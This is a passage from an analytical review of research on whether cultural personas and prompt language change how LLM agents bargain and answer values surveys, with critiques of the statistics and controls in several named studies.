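In a 2012 article, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the letters and disagreed with Greif. They found little evidence of collective boycotts. They also found that Maghribis took disputes to court and formed business associations with outsiders, much as European merchants did. Greif defended his interpretation in a reply.

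Both positions count against treating "trader" and "collectivist" as opposites. On Greif's account, the Maghribis were both professional traders and collectivists, while on Edwards and Ogilvie's, the label "collectivist" doesn't reliably predict how merchants ran their businesses. Neither side is arguing about how hard the Maghribis haggled with customers, and a merchant can be loyal to his network and still charge outsiders as much as possible.

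The Marwaris may well fit the same pattern. Timberg describes Marwari migrants who relied on one another for lodging, credit and work. A model with good knowledge of the Marwaris would associate them with both mutual support and sharp trading, but a one-off sale to a stranger would bring out only the sharp trading.

### Agents for six small-scale societies

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) is the most direct attempt to make models play bargaining games as members of particular cultures. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The paper's "synthetic cultural agents" represent the Hadza of Tanzania, the Machiguenga of Peru, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Aché of Paraguay, the Orma of Kenya and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil.

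For each society, a program ran a Google search on what characterises its people, downloaded the top pages and cut them into chunks of 2,000 words. It then selected the ten most relevant chunks, and GPT-4 used them to write a profile covering topics such as economy, kinship and values. The profile went into GPT-3.5's system prompt, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

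The stake was 10 dollars, which the prompt described as a day's work. As proposers, the agents answered yes or no when asked whether they would offer 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, instead of choosing an offer themselves. As responders, they answered the same kind of question about accepting an offer. González Bonorino and colleagues asked each question 100 times.

The study compared the six agents using the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which checks whether groups differ in how often they answer yes to offers of the same size. The statistic was 60.8 for proposers and 27.7 for responders, with p-values far below 0.001. Those p-values match a test with one degree of freedom, although comparing six groups takes five. Recalculating the proposers' statistic from the published counts gives about 257, so the agents certainly answered differently. Without the Yanomami agent, it drops to about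 77, so much of the difference comes from the one society with no human results for comparison.

Statistical significance is weak evidence here, because any change of wording can change a model's answers. The 100 repetitions are samples from one profile, so they don't represent 100 members of a society. To find out how much of the difference is due to culture, researchers would need several independently written profiles of each society and a placebo prompt, such as a profile of an invented people.

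The more important claim is that the agents "qualitatively resemble" real people. The table compares the five agents that have human counterparts with the field results González Bonorino and colleagues collected. Each agent's offer is the average of all the offers it agreed to make, calculated from the published counts. "Low" means up to 20% for people and 10% to 30% for agents.

| Society | Most common human offer | Agent's average offer | Low offers rejected by people | Low offers rejected by agent |
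|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 30% | 55% | 43% | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 57% | 10% | 54% |
| Tsimané | 25% | 56% | 0% | 68% |
| Orma | 30% | 58% | 0% | 72% |
| Aché | 50% | 55% | 0% | 73% |

The resemblance is slight. The Hadza reject low offers most often in both columns, but the Aché rejected none, whereas the Aché agent rejected almost as many as the Hadza agent. González Bonorino and colleagues write that the Hadza agent rejected low offers significantly more often than both the Tsimané and the Machiguenga agents, but their pairwise tests support this only for the Machiguenga (p = 0.001, against 0.205 for the Tsimané).

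The agents' offers hardly vary between cultures. The most common offer among the Aché was more than three times that among the Machiguenga, but the Machiguenga agent's average offer was two points higher than the Aché agent's. The Machiguenga are well known among economists for their low offers, yet their agent was the most willing of all to give away 60%, answering yes 75 times out of 100.

Most of the agents' behaviour looks like that of GPT-3.5 without a profile. The model also agreed most often to an offer of 60%, and it rejected nearly every offer of 50% or less. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the agents' high rejection rates might come from recent contact with markets, which the web pages could have reflected. That is possible, but it's simpler to assume that the profiles only partly overrode the model's default behaviour.

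They also report that the agents for societies that cooperate mainly within the family were more self-interested. In the dictator game, the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents agreed to give nothing in 21 and 20 of 100 runs respectively, compared with only 3 for the Aché agent, which fits the ethnography. However, the six agents together agreed to only 178 of the 6,600 splits the researchers proposed, or less than 3%. A person dividing 10 dollars has to choose some split, so an agent that rejects almost all of them hasn't shown how generous it is.

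A single "representative member" also can't reproduce the variation within a society. Tsimané villages differ in how much their members share, and Hadza in smaller camps give less. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are based mostly on outsiders' accounts, including Wikipedia and *National Geographic*.

A current model might do much better than GPT-3.5 with the same profiles, though González Bonorino and colleagues report comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

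### Cultural prompts on surveys

The case that models know about real cultural differences is stronger when they answer questions about values. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o ten questions from international values surveys. When the prompt named no country, the answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, for 107 countries and territories. They placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of values and measured their distance from real respondents' answers.

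When GPT-4o was told to answer as someone from a particular country, the average distance between its answers and those of real people there fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers became more accurate for 71% of countries. Jordan had one of the biggest improvements, from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model had useful information about Jordanian values that it didn't use by default. But GPT-4o had answered almost exactly like a Finn without any instruction, and telling it to be Finnish raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, possibly because it exaggerates what makes Finns different.

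Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang found in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025) that GPT gave more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English, meaning answers that put more weight on relationships and the group. In an exploratory analysis, asking the model in English to take the role of a Chinese person moved its answers towards those it gave in Chinese, so a cultural label can have a similar effect to a change of language. These comparisons do not show whether the answers match what Chinese people think.

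*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares American and Chinese models, each in its own language, with Hofstede's scores for the two countries. The models' differences followed the human pattern. But the comparison includes only debate statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. It therefore can't show how often they differ, and the agreement with Hofstede may look stronger than it would across all statements.

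*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. It uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as reading a newspaper or flirting in a given situation. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to predict each society's average rating.

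The models' estimates varied far too little between societies, with a spread 43% to 49% of the real one. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were more permissive. For a typical scenario, their correlation with survey results was 0.23 to 0.33, and correcting for noise in the data raised this only to 0.26 to 0.40.

This knowledge is real but limited. It also counts against the simplest stereotype explanation. If models just applied exaggerated ideas about each culture, their estimates should have overstated the differences between societies. But predicting an average rating is different from playing a role, and a model might exaggerate only when it has to act like a member of the group.

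Accuracy was much better for kissing, flirting and other behaviour that people may find vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviour, so the training text contains more about them. If that's right, models might also be more accurate about haggling, because guidebooks and business manuals discuss it at length. But these texts are also full of stereotypes, so a model could learn a lot about haggling customs without learning how people actually bargain.

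Fine cultural distinctions seem especially hard for models to reproduce. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic version of the survey, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. There is presumably far less text about the difference between Marwari and Gujarati merchants than about these two countries, so that distinction may be even harder to reproduce.

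### Simulations built on Hofstede scores

Some researchers give models cultural information as numbers. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, created 200 agents each for Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China. They drew each agent's values from a range centred on Hofstede's national scores, so agents from the same place varied somewhat. They also added personal backgrounds and used the local official language, with English for Hong Kong. They then compared the agents' emotional responses to pointless paperwork and delays with those of real people in the same scenario.

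For Germany, GPT-4o correctly named the three leading emotions with and without the cultural information. For mainland China, GPT-5 and Qwen3-max scored 0.20 either way, meaning they got one emotion out of three right, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.42 to 0.10 when the information was added. None of the models put fear in the top three, although it was one of the main reactions in the Chinese experiment. Ni and colleagues conclude that cultural prompting was largely ineffective. They tested only one scenario, and the human benchmark may be inaccurate because it comes from software that reads facial expressions.

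Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, got somewhat better results with simulated employees from six nations. They adjusted the employees' personality traits using Hofstede's scores, then had models rate how engaged, creative, trusting and safe each employee felt at work. The differences between nations went in the expected direction in up to 75% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. But the expected directions also came from Hofstede. Passing this test therefore shows that a model carried the information in the prompt through to its ratings, but not that those ratings match how people in the six countries feel about their work.

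The effect of model size is harder to interpret. Gemma-3-27B barely separated the six nations, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B separated them strongly. If cultural differences in the output came mainly from knowledge, the larger model should have shown them at least as clearly. The smaller model may have been too sensitive to the cultural information in the prompt, or the larger model's small differences may be more accurate, given how much people vary within each nation. Vaid and Whillans rank the larger model as the best overall compromise on their benchmark, which slightly favours the second explanation, but two models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

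### Published results, and the lack of bargaining evidence

Even a good match with human results could come from recall of published experiments. Henrich's experiments are among the most cited in economics, and descriptions of them are almost certainly in the models' training data. An agent that offers 26% as a Machiguenga may be repeating a published figure. Profiles that draw on web searches could also supply the figure, because a page about the Machiguenga could mention the experiments. This matters less for the synthetic cultural agents, since they didn't match the published offers, but it would matter a great deal for a newer model that did.

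There are two good ways round the problem. One is to record a model's predictions for a society before anyone runs the experiment there, which González Bonorino and colleagues call the ideal test. Their Yanomami agent could provide such a prediction, but nobody seems to have done the fieldwork. The other is to change the game enough that no published answer applies, as with the three-turn ultimatum game, on which GPT-4 did poorly.

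Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use. An agent whose survey answers favour sharing could still hold out for the highest price, particularly if its system prompt includes an instruction to maximise profit. For people, researchers have at least shown that answers to values surveys correlate with some real behaviour.

The obvious next step would be to give a bargaining agent an explicitly collectivist prompt and measure the price. No published experiment appears to have done this, though several come close:

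- *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) uses prompts that spell out a culture's values, such as "individualistic values" for an English-speaking agent. But its agents negotiate over contentious opinions, and there is nothing to buy or sell.
- *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) has 1,000 agents play the ultimatum game. Each has the measured traits of a real person, including country of residence, mixed in with 21 behavioural indicators, so the effect of country alone isn't visible.
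- *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) simulates a dispute between a buyer and a seller over such things as a refund and an apology. It takes its scenario from *KODIS* (2025), a collection of disputes between people from many cultures, but it gives the agents personalities and priorities, not cultures.

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) comes closest to a price test. Eom and Khandwekar had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over the same 12 second-hand goods and rentals in English and in Korean. The agents reached a deal in 77% of the Korean negotiations and 53% of the English ones. Buyers opened with nearly the same offers in both languages, but sellers conceded more in Korean.

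This result does not establish that the model was reproducing a more relationship-minded culture. The prompts never mentioned Korean culture, and the goods, dollar prices and locations all stayed American. The experiment did not compare the model with Korean negotiators, and the studies by Brett, Adair and their colleagues give no reason to expect people from East Asia to go easy on a stranger. Eom and Khandwekar say the experiment is not evidence about how Koreans bargain. They suggest that a translated instruction, such as the one to be headstrong, may simply sound stronger or weaker in Korean than in English.

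## The case that wording and language explain the shifts

Sceptics can question most of the evidence on cultural framings on two grounds. First, any words added to a prompt can change what a model does, even words unrelated to the task. Second, a new language changes much besides culture, including how well the model writes and understands its instructions. For example, if an instruction reads more strongly in Korean than in English, it can change the negotiated price without the model drawing on any cultural knowledge or stereotype.

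Both doubts are justified, and no published bargaining experiment seems to have the controls needed to settle them. But they don't account for every shift, because a few go in one direction too consistently to be random.

### House numbers and programming languages

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea of a placebo from drug trials to prompts. A placebo prompt includes an irrelevant cue to measure how much a model's answers change when the added words shouldn't matter.

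They used nine types of cue. Four have a clear link to a part of the world: a country, a personal name, a food and a word for a relative. The other five have little or no such link and served as placebos: a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each type had 30 cues, such as sushi and biryani for food, and each cue appeared in five wordings.

The models then answered 50 questions from each of four collections. Two were meant to be culturally sensitive: EtiCor, on etiquette in different regions, and CALI, on inferences that Americans and Indians may draw differently. The other two were meant to be neutral: science questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and everyday moral judgements from ETHICS. Each model gave 270,000 answers in total.

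If a model responds to the cultural meaning of cues, its answers should change most when a cultural cue accompanies a question about etiquette. Mentioning a food shouldn't change its answers about chemistry, and a placebo cue such as a house number shouldn't change any answers. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much the answers varied across the 30 cues of each type. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this test because their answers varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural cues. With Llama, naming India as the country changed 7 of the 50 science answers, while naming biryani as the food changed 14.

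Some of the written answers show how this happens. One question was whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses because you admire them. When asked how a learner of the programming language Groovy would respond, Llama judged the sentence by its grammar and called it acceptable. When asked about a learner of Java, it judged the act morally and called it unacceptable.

A bargaining experiment needs the same control. Suppose a seller agent gets 47 with the plain prompt and 52 as a "Marwari trader". If it also gets 51 when the prompt says it lives at number 44, the Marwari result is little evidence that the stereotype caused the shift. This matters especially for *The Language of Bargaining*, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had a large influence on its averages.

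However, Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, not whether they changed in the right direction. Mentioning a country might change ten etiquette answers to match local custom, and mentioning a house number might change ten others at random, but the two cues would score the same. The study therefore shows that a change after a cultural cue is poor evidence of cultural knowledge, but it does not show that the cue had no cultural effect.

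*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) supports this distinction. It compared the ratings that GPT-4o and Claude gave with plain prompts, with descriptions of a person and with irrelevant information. The irrelevant information changed the ratings substantially, sometimes by more than the descriptions did, but those changes followed no clear pattern. The changes from the descriptions were more systematic, so the direction of a shift is more informative than its size.

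### Why GPT-4 was the exception

GPT-4 came closest to the expected pattern. Its answers varied least overall on every collection except ETHICS. On ETHICS, they varied most on dilemmas that different cultures might resolve differently, so some of that variation may have been appropriate. In the published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues doubt cultural prompting only for models whose answers shift with arbitrary cues, and they note that some of the supposedly neutral questions were culturally sensitive.

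The study didn't test why GPT-4 was more stable, but two reasons are plausible. GPT-4 may have been better at identifying irrelevant cues, whereas Llama and Mistral often used such cues in their answers. For example, when asked where recent immigrants to the United States had mostly come from, they gave answers based on the region in the prompt. GPT-4 may also have assigned higher probabilities to its answers. An extra sentence is unlikely to change an answer that a model gives a probability of 99%, but it could easily change one at 55%.

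If certainty is the main reason, we can infer little about bargaining from GPT-4's result. Unlike an exam question, a seller's choice between asking for 52 and 54 has no right answer. Even a very capable model may rate several prices about equally good, so a small change in the prompt could affect which one it picks.

### Newer models are still sensitive to wording

Recent results suggest that the problem persists in better models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. The researchers wrote the agents' strategic persona in plain, descriptive and tabular formats.

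Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the plain version and 23% with the descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers matched the personas, but a prose description can still suggest things that a plain version doesn't, so some of the difference may come from meaning rather than format.

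The effect was also much larger when the models played each other. Changing the persona format from plain to descriptive shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and by 75 points against a copy of itself with the same persona format. The effect grew for Claude and Gemini too, but not for DeepSeek. In *The Language of Bargaining*, both agents also got the same language instruction. A small effect of wording on one agent's first message could have changed the other's reply, and the two could have moved further from the baseline with every turn.

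Research on personas had already found this sensitivity in older models. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and found that the effect of describing a person depended strongly on the prompt's wording and the model family. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt. Some begin "You are a…", some "Think of a…", and others imitate an interview. They may state a person's group, list it as a field in a form, or imply it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". An experimenter could likewise create a Marwari seller with a label, a form or a typical surname, and the three versions might ask different prices.

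Wording can have a large effect without any persona. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models from 11 families to vote in an imaginary scenario. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough others choose B. One version of the question states that choosing A guarantees survival. The other leaves readers to infer this and states that everyone survives if B wins a majority. The consequences are the same in both versions, except in an exact tie, which only one of them covers. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

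The share choosing B rose in all 11 families, from 10 points for DeepSeek's models to 100 points for Mistral's, so the shift was not random. The second wording draws attention to the group's survival, and the models apparently responded to that emphasis. A cultural description can work the same way. "In your culture, relationships come first" mentions relationships as well as culture, and the word "relationships" might lower the price on its own.

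### Changes that made little difference

Not every change of wording has a large effect, however. Ye and colleagues also presented the Prisoner's Dilemma in its standard form, in moral terms and in terms of risk. The largest difference in cooperation between these versions was 3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 9 for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 19 for GPT-5.2. They also varied the format of the game's history, for example by showing it as a table or as a narrative. This made a difference of 1 to 14 points, which was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2.

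A model's own tendencies can also matter greatly when the wording stays the same. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent got 20 tokens per round and could put some of them into a common pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. The prompts deliberately avoided suggesting a goal or a norm. On average, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4.

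In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the description of the agent mattered much more than the story around the game. An identity label is part of that description, so this result makes it more plausible that "Marwari trader" changes the price. But it also makes experiments on cultural framings harder to interpret, because the change may not come from what the model associates with Marwaris.

### What the language instruction combines

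Language adds further complications. The sentence behind the Marwadi result, "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly", changes at least four things at once:

- The agent has to write its messages in another language, so its words, its forms of politeness and the way it reads the other agent's replies all change.
- The prompt contains a name that often refers to a people as well as a language. An agent that reads "Punjabi" may associate it with Punjabis even if it writes every message in English.
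- The agent may be less fluent in the new language. It could make weaker arguments, misread an offer or repeat its last price because it has trouble writing a better reply.
- The agent could reasonably take the words "Negotiate accordingly" as a request to act in character.

The English agents had no corresponding sentence. A better comparison would have included English agents told to speak and bargain only in English and negotiate accordingly. Without that group, we can't separate the effect of a particular language from that of having any such instruction. For example, the larger trades in the resource exchange game may come from the presence of an instruction rather than from the language it names.

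Comparing the Indian languages with one another removes this problem, since their prompts use the same sentence. But the group name and the model's fluency both still change from one language to the next. If Marwadi sellers get higher prices than Gujarati ones, the model may associate Marwadis more strongly with trade, or it may be worse at writing Marwadi. Weak fluency could raise or lower the price, depending on whether it leads the buyer or the seller to give in.

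### The same bargain in English and Korean

The experiment by Eom and Khandwekar avoids two of these complications, because its prompts never name a people or tell the agent which language to use. The instructions are simply in English or Korean. (The rules for formatting the answer stay in English in both conditions.)

The 12 scenarios, two each for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics, came from CraigslistBargain, a collection of negotiations based on American classified ads. The buyer and the seller each had a private target price. The seller opened at the listing price, and each negotiation lasted up to 16 turns. Besides the language, Eom and Khandwekar varied the buyer's persona (cooperative, headstrong or neutral) and whether the seller urgently needed cash. They ran each of the 12 combinations three times per scenario, for 432 negotiations, and dropped two English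 runs with unreadable output.

Of the remaining 430 negotiations, 77.3% of those in Korean ended in a deal, compared with 52.5% of those in English, a gap of 24.8 points (95% confidence interval 15.7 to 34.7). Korean had more deals in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and in the other, every negotiation succeeded in both languages. If language made no difference, the chance that the same language would have more deals in all 11 scenarios would be about one in a thousand.

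The buyers' opening offers differed by only 2.4% of the distance between the two targets, which could easily be chance. Korean-language sellers then conceded more than English-language sellers, by 35% of that distance, while Korean-language buyers conceded 9% less. The language therefore didn't have its effect by changing the buyer's opening offer.

The gap depended heavily on the buyer's persona:

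| Buyer persona | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

About two-thirds of the overall gap comes from the neutral buyers, which had no persona instruction. In English, when the seller wasn't in a hurry, only 4 of their 36 negotiations ended in a deal. The buyer walked away in 28 of the 32 failures, typically within eight turns, after treating its target price as a hard limit. Eom and Khandwekar warn that this low baseline makes the size of the language gap specific to their prompt and model.

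The low baseline explains only part of the effect. Without that one combination of neutral buyer and unhurried seller, the average gap would still be about 22 points. Without any neutral buyers, it would be about 13 points.

In English, the headstrong buyers made more deals than the neutral buyers, even though they were told to hold firmly to the target and concede slowly. This is probably because their instructions also allowed concessions when the deal would otherwise collapse, which implies that the buyer may pay more than its target. The neutral prompt doesn't make this clear. In Korean, the neutral buyers made more deals than the headstrong ones, as one would expect. Gemini may therefore have treated "target price" as a limit more often than it did the corresponding Korean phrase. If so, much of the apparent cultural difference came from the translation of an ordinary phrase.

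Prices are harder to compare because the language also affected which negotiations ended in a deal. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's, the average price was 0.51 in English and 0.26 in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar use this difference only to describe the deals that were reached, since most scenarios had no deal in at least one combination.

Cooperative buyers paid less in Korean than in English. With an unhurried seller, they paid 0.70 in Korean and 0.94 in English, and with an urgent seller, they paid 0.43 and 0.75. Because 142 of their 144 negotiations ended in a deal, different rates of walking away can't fully explain the gap. The cooperative persona may sound weaker in Korean, which would make the buyer concede less, or the sellers may give in more easily in Korean.

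The Korean agents were also more polite. According to labels from a second model, Korean sellers softened 11.7% of their rejections, counter-offers and similar moves, compared with 3.6% for English sellers. No one systematically checked these labels against human judgements, and the difference doesn't show that politeness caused the deals.

Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash as both agents. The Korean runs again ended in a deal more often, 48.6% against 34.7%, and their sellers again conceded more. But the confidence interval for the 13.9-point gap reaches down to zero, and the gap was spread fairly evenly across the three personas. Excluding the 12 Korean runs in which the agents wrote only in English didn't change the gap. These results support the direction of the effect but not the explanation based on neutral buyers, which may be specific to Gemini.

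Eom and Khandwekar acknowledge another limitation besides the translated instructions. Both agents always used the same language, so we don't know whether the buyer's language, the seller's language or the combination made the difference. Testing a mixed pair, with a Korean-speaking buyer and an English-speaking seller, would help to answer this.

A translation can easily add something that wasn't in the original. Eom and Khandwekar had Gemini translate the ads into Korean and one Korean speaker check them line by line. In 4 of the 12 descriptions, Gemini had added a friendly closing line, such as an invitation to message the seller. Eom and Khandwekar removed these lines, which would have made only the Korean ads seem warmer. An experimenter who didn't check might have mistaken the effect of these lines for Korean friendliness.

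### Uneven skill across languages

Part of a language effect may be a difference in skill. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, had models play three negotiation games in English, German and Italian. In one, Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items that they value differently. They talk first and then submit secret proposals, and if together they claim more items than there are, both get nothing. These rules make it a better test of integrative bargaining than the resource exchange game.

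The goods and their values were the same in all three languages. The table gives each model's score out of 100, which combines how often it followed the rules with how efficient its deals were.

| Model | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 87.9 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 75.7 | 82.9 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4, with reasoning | 94.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
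| GPT-OSS 120B, with reasoning | 50.0 | 34.9 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 59.0 | 42.4 | 28.9 |

Most of these models did best in English, but GPT-5 mini did best in German. DeepSeek's score in Italian was less than half its score in English. With only 40 games per language, the smaller differences may be chance. Italian culture is not a plausible explanation for DeepSeek's low score at dividing things up.

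Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through the problem before it answers, affected some models' scores more than language did. GPT-5's English score, for example, rose from 32.3 to 87.9. *The Language of Bargaining* limited its agents' reasoning, which may therefore have made them worse at the game and more easily influenced by wording.

The open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did nearly all their reasoning in English. When they negotiated in German, only 6% of their reasoning was in German, and when they negotiated in Italian, only 3% was in Italian. Claude 4 did 84% of its reasoning in the language of the game in both cases. GPT-5's reasoning isn't visible. If a model plans its offers in English, writing in another language is less likely to make it bargain in a completely different way. But the scores of GPT-OSS show that a model that reasons in English can still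 do better in some languages than in others.

More recent models do better, though unevenly. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. Scores in the median non-English language were 10% lower than in English, and running the games cost 31% more. Mistral Large 3 scored 54.6 in English and 12.3 in Maltese, but GPT-5.4 scored 92 in both. At least one model therefore no longer has serious trouble with a language that has little text on the public web.

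Some of the gaps are hard to explain by either culture or fluency. GPT-5.4 scored lowest in Romanian (74.1). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.0 in Spanish, lower than in any other language except Arabic and well below its 75.6 in Maltese. The cause may be the test materials. Models translated the prompts and the rules that a program used to read the answers, and native speakers checked only six languages, which didn't include Romanian or Spanish. Each language also had only one run.

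None of the 30 languages is Indian, and the games mostly test cooperation and communication, so we can't infer from these figures how a fluency problem would affect the price in the Buy-Sell game. But they make it unsafe to assume that a 2024 model bargains equally well in English and in Marwari, for which much less text is available.

### When the language has the opposite effect

If the language of a prompt evokes the culture of its speakers, a model should behave more like Chinese people when prompted in Chinese and more like Americans when prompted in English. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on an American pair of models, GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3, and a Chinese pair, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0. They ran eight tasks on which psychologists have reported differences between East Asians and North Americans,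 repeating each task 100 times for every combination of model and language.

In one task, the models described a complex picture. Psychologists have found that East Asians mention more of the background than Americans do, but the models mentioned more objects in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1). Hu and colleagues call this "cultural reversal" and suggest that English training text may simply encourage longer descriptions.

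ERNIE also showed a reversal when choosing which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians tend to pair things by relationship (the seagull and the sky) and Americans by category (the two animals), but ERNIE paired by relationship more often in English than in Chinese.

Other results did follow the human pattern. In Chinese, the models drew landscapes with more objects and gave slightly more weight to collective causes when explaining why an employee was always late. Across all 18 measures, the effect of language matched the human pattern on eight, contradicted it on seven and was absent on three. Someone who looked at only a few of these tasks could have found equally good evidence that language activates culture or that it does the opposite.

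The tasks on emotions suggest another reason for such results. When ERNIE rated in English how often it would ideally feel calm and similar emotions, it gave the maximum score of 5 in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues think that training models to be helpful and positive can hide any cultural tendencies. They conclude that models have a "machine culture" of their own, but this term describes the inconsistent results more than it explains them. The study used one set of models from each country, so it can't show that reversals are common, but it is a good reason to measure the direction of a language effect before assuming it.

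### Which shifts have a consistent direction?

The best reply to the sceptics is that if the extra words only affected the price at random, some wordings should raise it and others should lower it, and the average change over many wordings should be close to zero. A shift that persists across wordings, scenarios and models needs another explanation.

The Korean result meets much of this standard, because none of the 12 scenarios showed the opposite effect and both models made more deals in Korean, although the experiment used only one wording of each instruction. Trades in the resource exchange game were also larger in all three Indian languages. First offers in Punjabi stayed lower under four wordings, though not always significantly. The Marwadi price lead hasn't been tested this way, because it comes from a single wording. The Gujarati results don't meet the standard, because the instruction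 pushed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in opposite directions.

A consistent direction in the shifts rules out only random disturbance. The models in Wang and Zhang's experiment shifted in the same direction in all 11 families, even though the prompts had nothing to do with culture. A word like "target" can have a consistent effect because of how a model processes it, and so can a language in which the model refuses less often.

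No single side effect of language seems to explain both experiments. Models may give in more easily outside English, which would fit the larger trades in the Indian languages and the additional deals in Korean. But then sellers should have received less in the Indian languages, as they did in Korean, and they received slightly more. A sceptic can still say that each language and each prompt had its own side effects, but that explanation is so flexible that it predicts very little.

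Lu, Song and Zhang found that asking GPT in English to take the role of a Chinese person moved its survey answers towards those it gave in Chinese. This is the hardest result for the sceptics to explain, because neither poor fluency nor a bad translation can account for it, and an irrelevant cue would be unlikely to produce the same shift by chance. But the match could equally come from a stereotype or from knowledge, and the answers were about values, not prices. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test for bargaining that varies the label and the language separately.

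## Whether a framing changes the deal or only the tone

An agent labelled "Marwari trader" might talk like a shopkeeper but make exactly the offers it would have made without the label. Someone reading the transcripts would see a cultural effect, but it would be only in the tone. The label could also raise the opening price while the messages stay as bland as before. So it helps to look at the offers and the words separately.

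### One bargain in two voices

An agent's strategy shows in its opening offer, the size and timing of its concessions, whether it walks away, and the final price. Its style is everything else in its messages.

Suppose a seller in the Buy-Sell game, with a minimum of 40, opens at 58. The buyer, who can pay up to 60, offers 44. The seller comes down to 55, the buyer goes up to 49, and the buyer then accepts the seller's next offer of 52. With a plain prompt, the seller's second message might be "I can come down to 55." With the Marwari label, it might be "You are my first customer today, and I can't send you away with nothing. For you, 55." If the other messages change in the same way but the offers are still 58, 55 and 52, only the style differs. In both runs, the seller concedes 3 each time and gets 60% of the bargaining zone.

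Now suppose the seller with the label opens at 64 and lowers its price by 3 at a time until the buyer accepts 55. The seller has changed its strategy, even if every message is as plain as "My price is 61." Its share rises to 75%.

In an intermediate case, the framing could change the deal without changing the seller's offers up to the point of acceptance. The buyer is a language model that reads the messages, so the speech about the first customer might persuade it to accept 55 straight away.

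Conversation made very little difference to the prices that language models negotiated in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, with copies of the same model as buyer and seller. The seller's minimum was 225,000 dollars and the buyer's maximum was 235,000. Each model negotiated 100 times, and the researchers compared free conversation with an exchange of numbers alone. The median price was the same in both conditions for two of the models and differed by only 300 and 500 dollars for the other two. However, an agent playing a vivid character might be more persuasive than one with no persona.

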